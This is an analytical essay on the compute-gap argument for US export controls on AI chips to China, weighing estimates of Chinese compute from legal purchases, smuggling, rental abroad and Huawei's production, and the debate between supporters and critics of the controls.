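# The compute-gap argument: is denying China AI chips the decisive lever in the AI race?

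## What the argument claims and who makes it

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies build and run their models on specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia is the leading designer of these chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Its export controls, which forbid sales or require a licence for them, also cover the memory that goes into such chips and some of the machines that make the chips. Many American supporters of strict controls defend them with the compute-gap argument. They argue that Chinese laboratories lack compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, more than they lack anything else, so denying them advanced chips does more than any other policy to keep the United States ahead.

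People often conflate three claims of different strength: that American firms have far more compute than Chinese firms, that the shortage slows Chinese laboratories down, and, most boldly, that denying China chips is decisive, meaning that it settles which country leads. A person can hold one of these without the others. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for example, accepts that the gap is large but denies that withholding chips will decide the contest.

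### Chips, training and inference

Companies use compute for training and inference. Training creates or improves a model. It includes the long final run on thousands of chips, the experiments before it, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. Inference means running a finished model for customers, for AI agents that carry out tasks on their own, or for further research. Both can use the same chips, so a laboratory with too few may have to choose between serving its users and building its next model.

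Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count misleads, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), which express a chip's peak arithmetic speed as a multiple of the speed of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A thousand chips with half the H100's speed come to 500 H100e. But peak speed on paper can differ from speed in use. For example, Chris McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the Ascend 910C, the best chip from the Chinese company Huawei, comes close to the H100 in its specifications, but researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek found that it performs only 60 percent as well.

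Memory also matters, especially for inference. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* explains that a running model has to fetch billions of stored values and do only a few simple calculations on each, so the processor often sits idle waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor, shortens the wait. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can read 8 terabytes per second from HBM, compared with 3.2 for the Ascend 910C, a difference that a count in H100e leaves out.

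### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. More compute yields AI that is more capable and more widely used.
2. China has far less compute than the United States.
3. Chips are what Chinese laboratories lack, rather than money, talent, data or electricity.
4. China can neither make enough chips of its own nor evade the controls soon.
5. Winning means holding a lead at the frontier, that is, in the most capable models.

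The conclusion depends on every premise. Premises 1 and 2 establish only that China is short of something useful. Premise 3 is that chips are the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output now, so more of anything else would help little. Premise 4 is that the shortage will last, and premise 5 is that a lead in models is valuable enough to justify a government's effort.

McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave perhaps the most compact version of the argument in December 2025. McGuire writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithmic innovation, applications and electricity generation, which leaves access to advanced computing power as the one foundation of the American edge. David Feith of the Hudson Institute was slightly more careful in *AI and the American Dream*, his June 2026 testimony to the Senate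 Banking Committee. He said the decisive factor "is likely to be compute" and called it China's principal chokepoint.

Support for premise 1 comes from scaling, the tendency of models to improve as developers use more compute on them. *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026 by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, attributes most past gains in capability to the use of more compute. It also describes a feedback loop in which better algorithms let a laboratory get more from its chips, while the experiments needed to find those algorithms use compute. A laboratory with more chips should therefore find more improvements, and the effect should strengthen as AI models do more of the research. McGuire adds that the compute behind a leading training run has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018, so a country whose chip supply grows more slowly than that falls further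 short each year.

Premise 2 is the least disputed, although estimates of the American advantage vary with what the analyst counts. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts it at roughly ten to one.

The proponents do not quite agree on premise 3. McGuire's list of Chinese strengths omits money. Anthropic says China has world-class talent, cheap energy and plenty of data, but that its laboratories also lack the revenue and capital to pay for the compute they would need. If that is right, chips are not their only shortage, and lifting the controls would not by itself give them American-sized data centres. Elsewhere, McGuire notes that American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, mainly because the Chinese companies cannot get the chips to fill such buildings. This investment gap supports or undermines premise 3,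 depending on whether the shortage of chips causes the shortage of money or the reverse.

Premise 4 covers both manufacturing and evasion. The manufacturing part starts with lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet light machines, which China cannot buy. McGuire reports that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is stuck at the "7-nanometre" generation, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Shortages of HBM further limit Chinese output.

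The proponents themselves, however, describe evasion as large. Feith cites a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, or about a third of the country's total compute. Chinese companies also use remote access, renting computing power in data centres abroad instead of importing the chips. Anthropic also accuses Chinese laboratories of large-scale distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. Huang, who had long played down smuggling, admitted under questioning in the Senate on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). So the second half of premise 4 describes what the proponents want policy to achieve. Anthropic forecasts that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24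 months if they close off both evasion and distillation. That is a reasonable case for tighter controls, but it fits poorly with the claim that the existing ones have already proved decisive.

### What counts as winning

The widest differences concern premise 5. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the prize as artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental work. Harithas writes that strategic planners think the first country to get there will usher in a "hundred-year dynasty". This reading complicates the rest of the argument, because to reach AGI China does not need as much compute as America, only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the American leaders. Harithas judged that China could already assemble a cluster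 as large as the biggest American one of the time, about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep pace up to several hundred thousand. The controls would constrain China later, when a single training run needs millions of chips, which Harithas expects by 2030 if current trends continue.

Anthropic considers the matter more urgent. In its paper, it expects transformative AI by 2028 and treats 2026 as the year in which policymakers can still secure the lead. It rejects the idea that the race has a finish line and divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability during the economic transition. It considers intelligence the most important, but acknowledges that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply.

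RAND's commentary departs furthest from the wording of premise 5. Writing in spring 2025, its author expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year and thought this mattered less than people feared. A country with limited compute can still concentrate it on one flagship model, but it cannot run AI throughout its economy. If AI systems are a kind of worker, a country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many of them. In this version of the argument, the lead is in total deployed compute, so a Chinese model at the top of a benchmark would not refute it.

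Which version a government accepts affects what it should control. A government worried about a single Chinese laboratory reaching AGI should focus most on the best chips and large clusters, while RAND's version implies that it should focus on China's total compute.

### Moolenaar's two proposals

Rep. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed two limits in an August 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* summarises. The first, a "rolling technical threshold", would let American firms sell China chips only slightly better than the best ones China makes in quantity, and would rise as Chinese chips improved. The second would hold China's total compute to 10 percent of America's.

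In April 2026 Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. Each year the Commerce Department would identify the most capable AI chip that China, or another listed adversary, produces at scale. A chip would qualify only if steady production of that one chip meets at least 25 percent of the adversaries' combined demand. Exporters could then apply to sell chips with up to 110 percent of that chip's performance. If no chip qualifies, Commerce would refuse every application. Chips that a Chinese firm designs but has made abroad do not count, which excludes the millions of chip dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for Huawei in breach of the rules.

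The SCALE Act would cap the total AI hardware held by China and other adversaries at a lower level than the letter proposed, although ChinaTalk described the bill as a move away from capping China's total. The Commerce Department would presume denial of any licence that took the adversaries' combined hardware, including what they rent abroad, above 5 percent of America's. If America has ten times as much as China, as RAND estimates, China alone already has about twice that limit, so the presumption would apply from the first day. As of mid-2026, the bill had no co-sponsors and had seen no action since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026).

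Other bills address ways around the controls. Feith urged senators to pass bills including the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines, the Remote Access Security Act on rented compute and the Chip Security Act on smuggling.

### The opposing view

Huang set out the main case against the argument in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said China has "plenty of compute already", and more than it would need to be dangerous. In his account, it has abundant electricity and can connect large numbers of weaker chips. It also employs about half of the world's AI researchers, whose better algorithms matter more than hardware. Huang concludes that withholding chips cannot keep China from building powerful models. He thinks it also does harm, because Chinese developers will write their software for Huawei's chips and the rest of the world may follow. For Huang, winning means that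 developers everywhere build on American technology, from the chips up to the applications. The written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee in December repeats this point and adds that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

Much of this does not dispute premise 2. Huang told Patel that the United States has a hundred times as much compute as anywhere else, a bigger gap than most supporters of the controls claim. They disagreed about the effect of a gap. Huang reasons as though further chips change little above some threshold. Patel, arguing the other side, treated more compute as continuing to add an advantage. He said the country with more of it reaches a dangerous capability sooner, has time to repair its defences, and can run a million copies of an AI hacker where its rival runs a thousand. Huang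 replied that such a head start would require China to have no compute at all, but that does not follow. A delay of some months could be useful even if China eventually reached the same capability, though how useful depends on how long the delay lasts.

Feith responds to the point about market share by arguing that selling chips to China may raise Nvidia's share there but also help Chinese companies compete against American cloud services, models and applications in third countries.

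Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls, by McGuire's figures, and Huang complained that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero (Fortune 2025). At the December hearing, Sen. Elizabeth Warren accused him of putting Nvidia's profits ahead of national security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells access to models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones. In the future it recommends, Chinese AI firms would no longer compete for customers outside a small group of autocracies. Huang made a similar point to Patel when he asked why one layer of the AI industry should lose an entire market for the benefit of another.

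The US government also gained a financial stake in August 2025, when the White House confirmed that it would take 15 percent of the revenue from certain chips that Nvidia and its rival AMD sell to China. In a statement reported by Axios (2025), Moolenaar objected that this gave the government a reason to approve sales. The share rose to 25 percent for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

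Some critics of the argument do not sell chips or models. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes premise 5 in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He has studied the history of more than ten general-purpose technologies, including electricity, and found that they took decades to change economies and armies. If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a year or two in the best model will not decide much, and the long-run drawbacks of the controls, such as a stronger Chinese chip industry, will matter more. Ding acknowledges that AI could break the pattern by speeding up its own development, but he gives this possibility little weight.

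### The controls, 2022 to 2026

American policy has followed neither side consistently. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster sees a long-term tightening that has gone "in fits and starts". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes the export rules.

| Date | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
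| October 2022 | The US bans exports to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better. | McGuire |
| 2023 | The US bans the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 limits. | CSIS, RAND |
| December 2024 | The US restricts exports of HBM. | McGuire |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. | Morrison Foerster |
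| April 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China. | Feith |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. | Morrison Foerster |
| July 2025 | The administration allows H20 sales again. | Feith |
| August 2025 | The White House confirms its 15 percent share of revenue from the H20 and AMD's MI308. | Axios |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. | McGuire, ABC News |
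| January 2026 | BIS begins case-by-case review of licences for the H200 and similar chips. | ABC News |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS states that sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies in third countries need a licence. | Feith |
| 19 November 2026 | A new rule requires licences for chips bound for data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. | Morrison Foerster |

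## How large the gap is: counts of chips

Chinese companies owned about 5 percent of the world's AI compute around the end of 2025, according to one estimate, and could use about 14 percent, according to another. The estimates are compatible because the lower one excludes chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Three ways of counting

The lower figure comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips the leading designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have sold, then uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to divide these chips among their owners. It puts all purchases by mainland Chinese customers into a single category. At the end of 2025 this category made up just over 5 percent of the total, less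 than the share of any one of the top American cloud companies, and its share had fallen over time. Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent, and Google alone owned about a quarter.

A country's share of chip ownership is only a rough guide to how many chips its leading laboratories can use. Epoch AI credits a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the data, and a chip that a Chinese company rents from an American one counts as American. The big American companies also use some of their chips for work that has little to do with building the best model, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

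In October 2026 Epoch released a second set of figures, which track where chips end up instead of who owns them. Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacture, so Epoch uses customs records to follow them and adds an estimate of the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China's share is larger when measured by the number of AI chips, at about 18 percent of the world total, which implies that its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

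The highest figure comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 attempt to add up every chip Chinese companies can use, wherever it is and however they got it. The total, which has four parts, was 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of the chips | H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
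| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Most of the legal chips were weak. China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, which come to only 224,000 H100e. It also bought 116,000 of the earlier H800s, which come to 116,000 H100e. Huawei is by far the largest Chinese manufacturer, with about 701,000 H100e from 1.25 million chips. Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, is second with 70,500 H100e.

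ChinaTalk had to rely on simulation to estimate smuggling and rental. It took the 2024 smuggling figure from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2025, it gave each unknown quantity a plausible range, had a computer draw values from those ranges 200,000 times, and used the median result. The simulation shows how much the answer could vary, but it cannot make up for missing facts. News of a single American prosecution raised the 2025 median from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

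### Reconciling the figures

Epoch estimates that the world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The table adds up ChinaTalk's parts one at a time and divides each running total by that figure, which explains most of the disagreement. The last column assumes that the United States held 75 percent of the total, an earlier Epoch estimate that 何 also reports.

| What the count includes | H100e | Share of world total | US advantage |
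|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% | 13 to 1 |
| All chips inside China, including smuggled ones and those of smaller Chinese makers | 1.82 million | 9% | 8 to 1 |
| All chips available to Chinese companies, including those they rent abroad | 2.85 million | 14% | 5 to 1 |

The 6 percent in the top row is close to Epoch's ownership figure, but this is a weak check because ChinaTalk took many of its sales numbers from Epoch. The 9 percent for all chips inside China allows a more useful check, since Epoch's customs data come from different records and give about 10 percent. These two figures are only loosely comparable, because the customs data cover chips from 2022 into 2026 and may miss some smuggled chips, while ChinaTalk estimated the stock at one point in time.

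Two other sources offer rough checks on ChinaTalk's figures. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's output at 507,000 AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. The total, 1.31 million, is within 5 percent of ChinaTalk's count. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed out, put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.) An H100 does about two petaflops with the 8-bit numbers that analysts use for H100e, and about one with more precise 16-bit numbers. So the official figure comes to 0.8 million H100e if officials meant 8-bit calculations and 1.6 million if they meant 16-bit. The larger result is not far from the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk found inside China.

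RAND's ten-to-one ratio falls between the first two rows of the table. None of these counts comes near the hundredfold American advantage that Huang described to Patel. The bottom row is the most relevant to the SCALE Act, which also counts rented hardware. By ChinaTalk's numbers, Chinese companies can use about 19 percent as much compute as America owns, nearly four times the bill's 5 percent ceiling.

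More than half of the 2.85 million H100e consists of chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or that smugglers brought in. If the United States could close both channels completely, the gap would roughly double. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) reaches a similar result. It compares the American stock with all the compute available to Chinese firms and estimates that strict enforcement would widen the 2027 gap from sixfold to twelvefold. This scenario also assumes that Washington withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200.

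All these shares are quickly going out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. That is more compute than ChinaTalk found in all of China a few months earlier. China's stock has grown too, and could rise sharply. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting to enter the mainland. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these chips would add about a third to the end-2025 stock inside China. ChinaTalk's count excludes H200 orders that were still pending.

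### What the conversion to H100e distorts

Converting chips by peak speed overstates Huawei's computing power. ChinaTalk counts each Ascend 910C as about 0.77 H100e, based on its specifications. If each chip instead delivers 60 percent of an H100's performance, as DeepSeek's researchers found, Huawei's contribution falls by about 109,000 H100e and the share of world compute inside China falls from 9.1 to 8.6 percent. This correction is small, but it doesn't account for faults in Huawei's software or the difficulty of making thousands of its chips work together.

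For running models, the error goes the other way. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but Nvidia gave it unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference. Counting every H20 as a full H100 would raise the stock inside China from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million. This exaggerates the effect on China's share, because a measure that included memory would also raise the count for many chips elsewhere. Epoch's new index of inference performance suggests that the increase would be large. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Still, the eight-to-one gap in H100e probably overstates how far behind China was in running models at the end of 2025, at least on the chips inside its borders.

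### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling, which Feith quoted to the Senate, comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The median estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations of missing or diverted chips, mostly from indictments and investigative journalism, add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But Epoch considers the true total almost certainly higher, because it thinks journalists and prosecutors miss most smuggling. The main unknown is the share they detect. Epoch's central guess is about a quarter, but it treats anything from 10 to 80 percent as plausible.

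Epoch's median is nearly 50 percent higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly because Epoch believes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each worth about 2.5 H100e. Using Epoch's median instead of ChinaTalk's raises the stock inside China to about 10 percent of the world total. Epoch's full range would put it between 8 and 15 percent.

Trade statistics give some independent evidence of smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The largest case in Epoch's list of allegations involves servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. At the same price per H100e, the $3.2 billion discrepancy would represent about 180,000 H100e. This figure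 can't simply be added to the other estimates, because the same servers may appear in both, and a gap in trade records can have innocent causes. But it does make the lowest estimates of smuggling harder to believe.

Feith's share of about a third is right for chips inside China. If the total also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, the share falls to about a fifth.

Even so, smuggling matters more than its share of the world total suggests. Epoch's median estimate is only 3 percent of that total, but it is about as much compute as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the time. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, writes that the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, more than 450,000 by one estimate, would fill one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Smuggling could not close the national gap, but it could in principle equip a serious competitor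 at the frontier. In practice, the chips are probably spread among many buyers. Nvidia does not service them, and ChinaTalk questions how well they would work in large clusters.

### Rented chips

Rental is the largest of the four parts of ChinaTalk's estimate, and the newsletter calls it "the mother of all uncertainties". Data centres in Southeast Asia account for most of the rental. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

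The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, projected that Chinese companies would be renting about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 and nearly three times as many, 2.8 million, a year later. Its 2026 figure is low compared with ChinaTalk's median, which had already passed 1 million in the spring, so there is little agreement on the starting point. By the end of 2027, rented capacity alone would equal the total that ChinaTalk found from all sources in April 2026. The projection predates the November 2026 rule on such data centres.

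The usefulness of these rented chips is also disputed. They include some of Nvidia's best, which Chinese companies cannot legally import, but ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use them for large training runs because of latency, the delay as data travels between China and a distant data centre. One reader objected that latency should not prevent training abroad, and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were a more likely obstacle. The objection seems sound, because the heavy data traffic during training passes between chips in the same building, and the engineers in China mostly need to send instructions and receive results. If so, rented chips may be the best training hardware that Chinese laboratories have, and leaving them out of the count understates what those laboratories can do.

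### Working backwards from demand

In the demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated how much work China's AI systems do and how many chips that work would require, rather than counting chips.

Corvino first estimates that inference in China keeps 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Business customers account for about 50,000 of these, the largest single item. Surveillance, military and industrial uses take another 45,000, the figure Corvino is least confident in. Some 300 million casual users, who ask a few short questions a day, need only about 1,000. Because chips that serve users stand idle at night and between requests, Corvino assumes they are busy 55 percent of the time, which raises the number China needs for inference to about 431,000 H100e.

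Training adds 128,000 H100e. Corvino started with the computing time that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised it by half, suspecting that Chinese laboratories understate what they use. Scaled to all Chinese developers, this comes to 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent of capacity, each H100e supplies 2,336 hours, so training requires 128,000 of them. Inference and training together require at least 558,000 H100e.

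The figure of 558,000 is only a fifth of ChinaTalk's supply-side total. Corvino accounts for the difference by assuming that 20 percent of China's chips are in operation at any moment, which implies a total of 2.8 million (558,000 divided by 0.2). The two authors did not compare results until they had finished, and ChinaTalk took the match as a sign that the number may be about right.

This estimate is weak evidence because it depends almost entirely on the assumed 20 percent. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. The same workload implies 5.6 million H100e at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. Across that range, each additional percentage point lowers the estimate by an average of 186,000 H100e, about as much as all the chips from China's smaller manufacturers.

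The calculation also appears to allow for idle chips twice. The 558,000 H100e that it divides by 0.2 already includes spare chips for quiet nights and for the months between training runs. If 20 percent is the share of the fleet working at a given moment, the calculation should divide only the compute in use, which is 237,000 H100e for inference plus a yearly average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing that total of 271,000 by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published answer and less than ChinaTalk counted inside China alone. The two totals also do not cover the same chips. Corvino's 20 percent refers to chips that China has purchased, while the supply-side 2.8 million includes about a million that Chinese companies rent, and few companies would rent chips and leave most of them unused.

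### An idle fleet and a shortage

If four in five Chinese chips really were idle, the compute-gap argument would be weaker, because China would not obviously be short of chips and something else would have to be holding its laboratories back.

Corvino's explanation is that many chips are in transit, in clusters that engineers are still setting up, waiting between training runs, or in reserve. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) allow four months between the sale of a Huawei chip and its first use. At the production rate SemiAnalysis gives for 2025, Huawei would make about 270,000 chips in that time, or a fifth of its total output for 2024 and 2025. Delivery and installation delays might therefore explain why 20 percent of the fleet would be idle, but not 80 percent.

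Chips are also not interchangeable. Training the best models takes the best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, and Corvino points out that China could have too few of them even with plenty of compute for inference. A laboratory waiting for a cluster of Blackwells gains little from idle H20s in another company's data centre.

Demand may also have caught up with supply. Global use of AI models, measured by the amount of text they process, has been growing about fivefold a year. If Chinese inference grew at that rate while training stayed level, the minimum requirement would rise from 558,000 H100e to about 2.3 million within a year, more than 80 percent of a fleet of 2.8 million. Large reserves in early 2026 could have become a shortage by the autumn, even without any change in the controls. In September 2026 Huawei postponed global sales of its AI chips because it could not meet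 demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). This is consistent with a shortage, since customers with large numbers of suitable chips standing idle would have little reason to queue for more.

The most likely explanation is that Corvino's figure of 20 percent was too low, and that much of the idle capacity was in unsuitable chips or in the wrong places. If so, Chinese laboratories may be short of good chips in large clusters even when the national total looks sufficient.

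### The largest sites

Large training runs need many chips in one place. To see how much compute China has concentrated, Cottier and Bye studied a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs. Nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much power the computers can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI hardware, and moving fans and water vapour suggested that three of them were in operation. Cottier and Bye used the dates when these buildings opened to infer which Huawei chips were probably inside, arriving at about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B.

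Together these come to 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That gives Horinger about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even the top of the range would be only an eighth. In a wide search for other large Chinese sites, Cottier and Bye found two that were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it: a second Huawei campus, at Wuhu, and one that the data-centre company VNET runs in Ulanqab. They could have missed a site, but one the size of Colossus 2 would be hard to hide because it would need more than half of all the compute that ChinaTalk found in China.

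The gap between the largest sites, 14 to 1, is wider than the gap between the national stocks, 8 to 1, partly because the national figures are from the end of 2025 and the site figures are from late 2026. The difference may also reflect how China distributes its chips. By August 2026, Horinger had received only about 11 percent of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold.

Harithas judged that China could match the biggest American cluster, which then had about 100,000 chips. That holds up in the sense that Horinger has slightly more chips than that, but the largest American site has since grown to more than a million H100e. A Chinese laboratory that wanted more compute in one place than Horinger offers might find it in Southeast Asia, which satellite surveys of China would not cover.

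Horinger is growing slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* forecasts that the fourth building will open in December 2026, bringing the site to 104,000 H100e, and a fifth in early 2028, bringing it to 141,000. That is about an eighth of what Colossus 2 already had in November 2026.

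## Whether China can make enough chips of its own

Horinger can grow only as fast as Huawei delivers chips, and Huawei makes most of the AI compute that China produces. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, nearly twice as many as in 2025, with a combined speed of about 880,000 H100e. Epoch expected Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips with a combined speed of 23 million H100e. On these estimates, Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each about a seventh as fast, and their combined speed would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, the figure would be 6 percent.

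### Where the controls bite

Huawei designs its Ascend AI chips, and SMIC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, each of which holds dozens of rectangular dies. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging company joins the dies and the memory into a single chip. American and allied controls restrict the best printing machines and HBM, but not most of the machines that bond dies together.

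According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019 if the United States had not pressed the Dutch government to block the sale. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes a chip's most detailed layers several times, which is slower and costlier. Its densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030, since SMIC's next process will be only about 20 percent denser.

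SMIC also has to discard a larger share of the chips it makes than TSMC does. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put its yield, the share of dies that work, below 50 percent for 7-nanometre chips, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. Yield falls steeply with size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch, a production line that gets 70 percent working dies for a small phone chip would get only 12 percent for an 800-square-millimetre die.

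McGuire noticed that Huawei's planned new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, is slower than the 910C it follows, probably because Huawei shrank the dies to improve the yield. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of them from TSMC. For the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, that would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent, but the chip is only half as fast as an H100.

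Memory is the tighter limit for now. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produces ordinary memory chips in quantity but has only begun to stack them into HBM. SemiAnalysis calculated in September 2025 that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity, but that the HBM shortage would leave many of them unused. In trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC, which supported the view that memory was the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis estimated that with enough memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or about 3.9 million H100e. That is more than four times what Epoch expects Huawei to make, but a sixth of Nvidia's output.

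The Chinese business writer 罗 (2026) reports in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* that Huawei executive Yu Chengdong said China's advanced chip factories cannot meet the demand for both phone chips and AI chips. If he is right, SMIC is closer to its limit than SemiAnalysis thought. Epoch's forecasts to 2028 treat memory as the limit, so a shortage of SMIC capacity would make them too high.

### The memory behind 1.5 million chips

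Epoch got its figure of 1.5 million by estimating how much memory Huawei could get from each source and matching that memory to the chips that can use it. The last column below multiplies Epoch's chip counts by each model's peak speed.

| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory of a kind that CXMT already makes in quantity | 750,000 | 380,000 |
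| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

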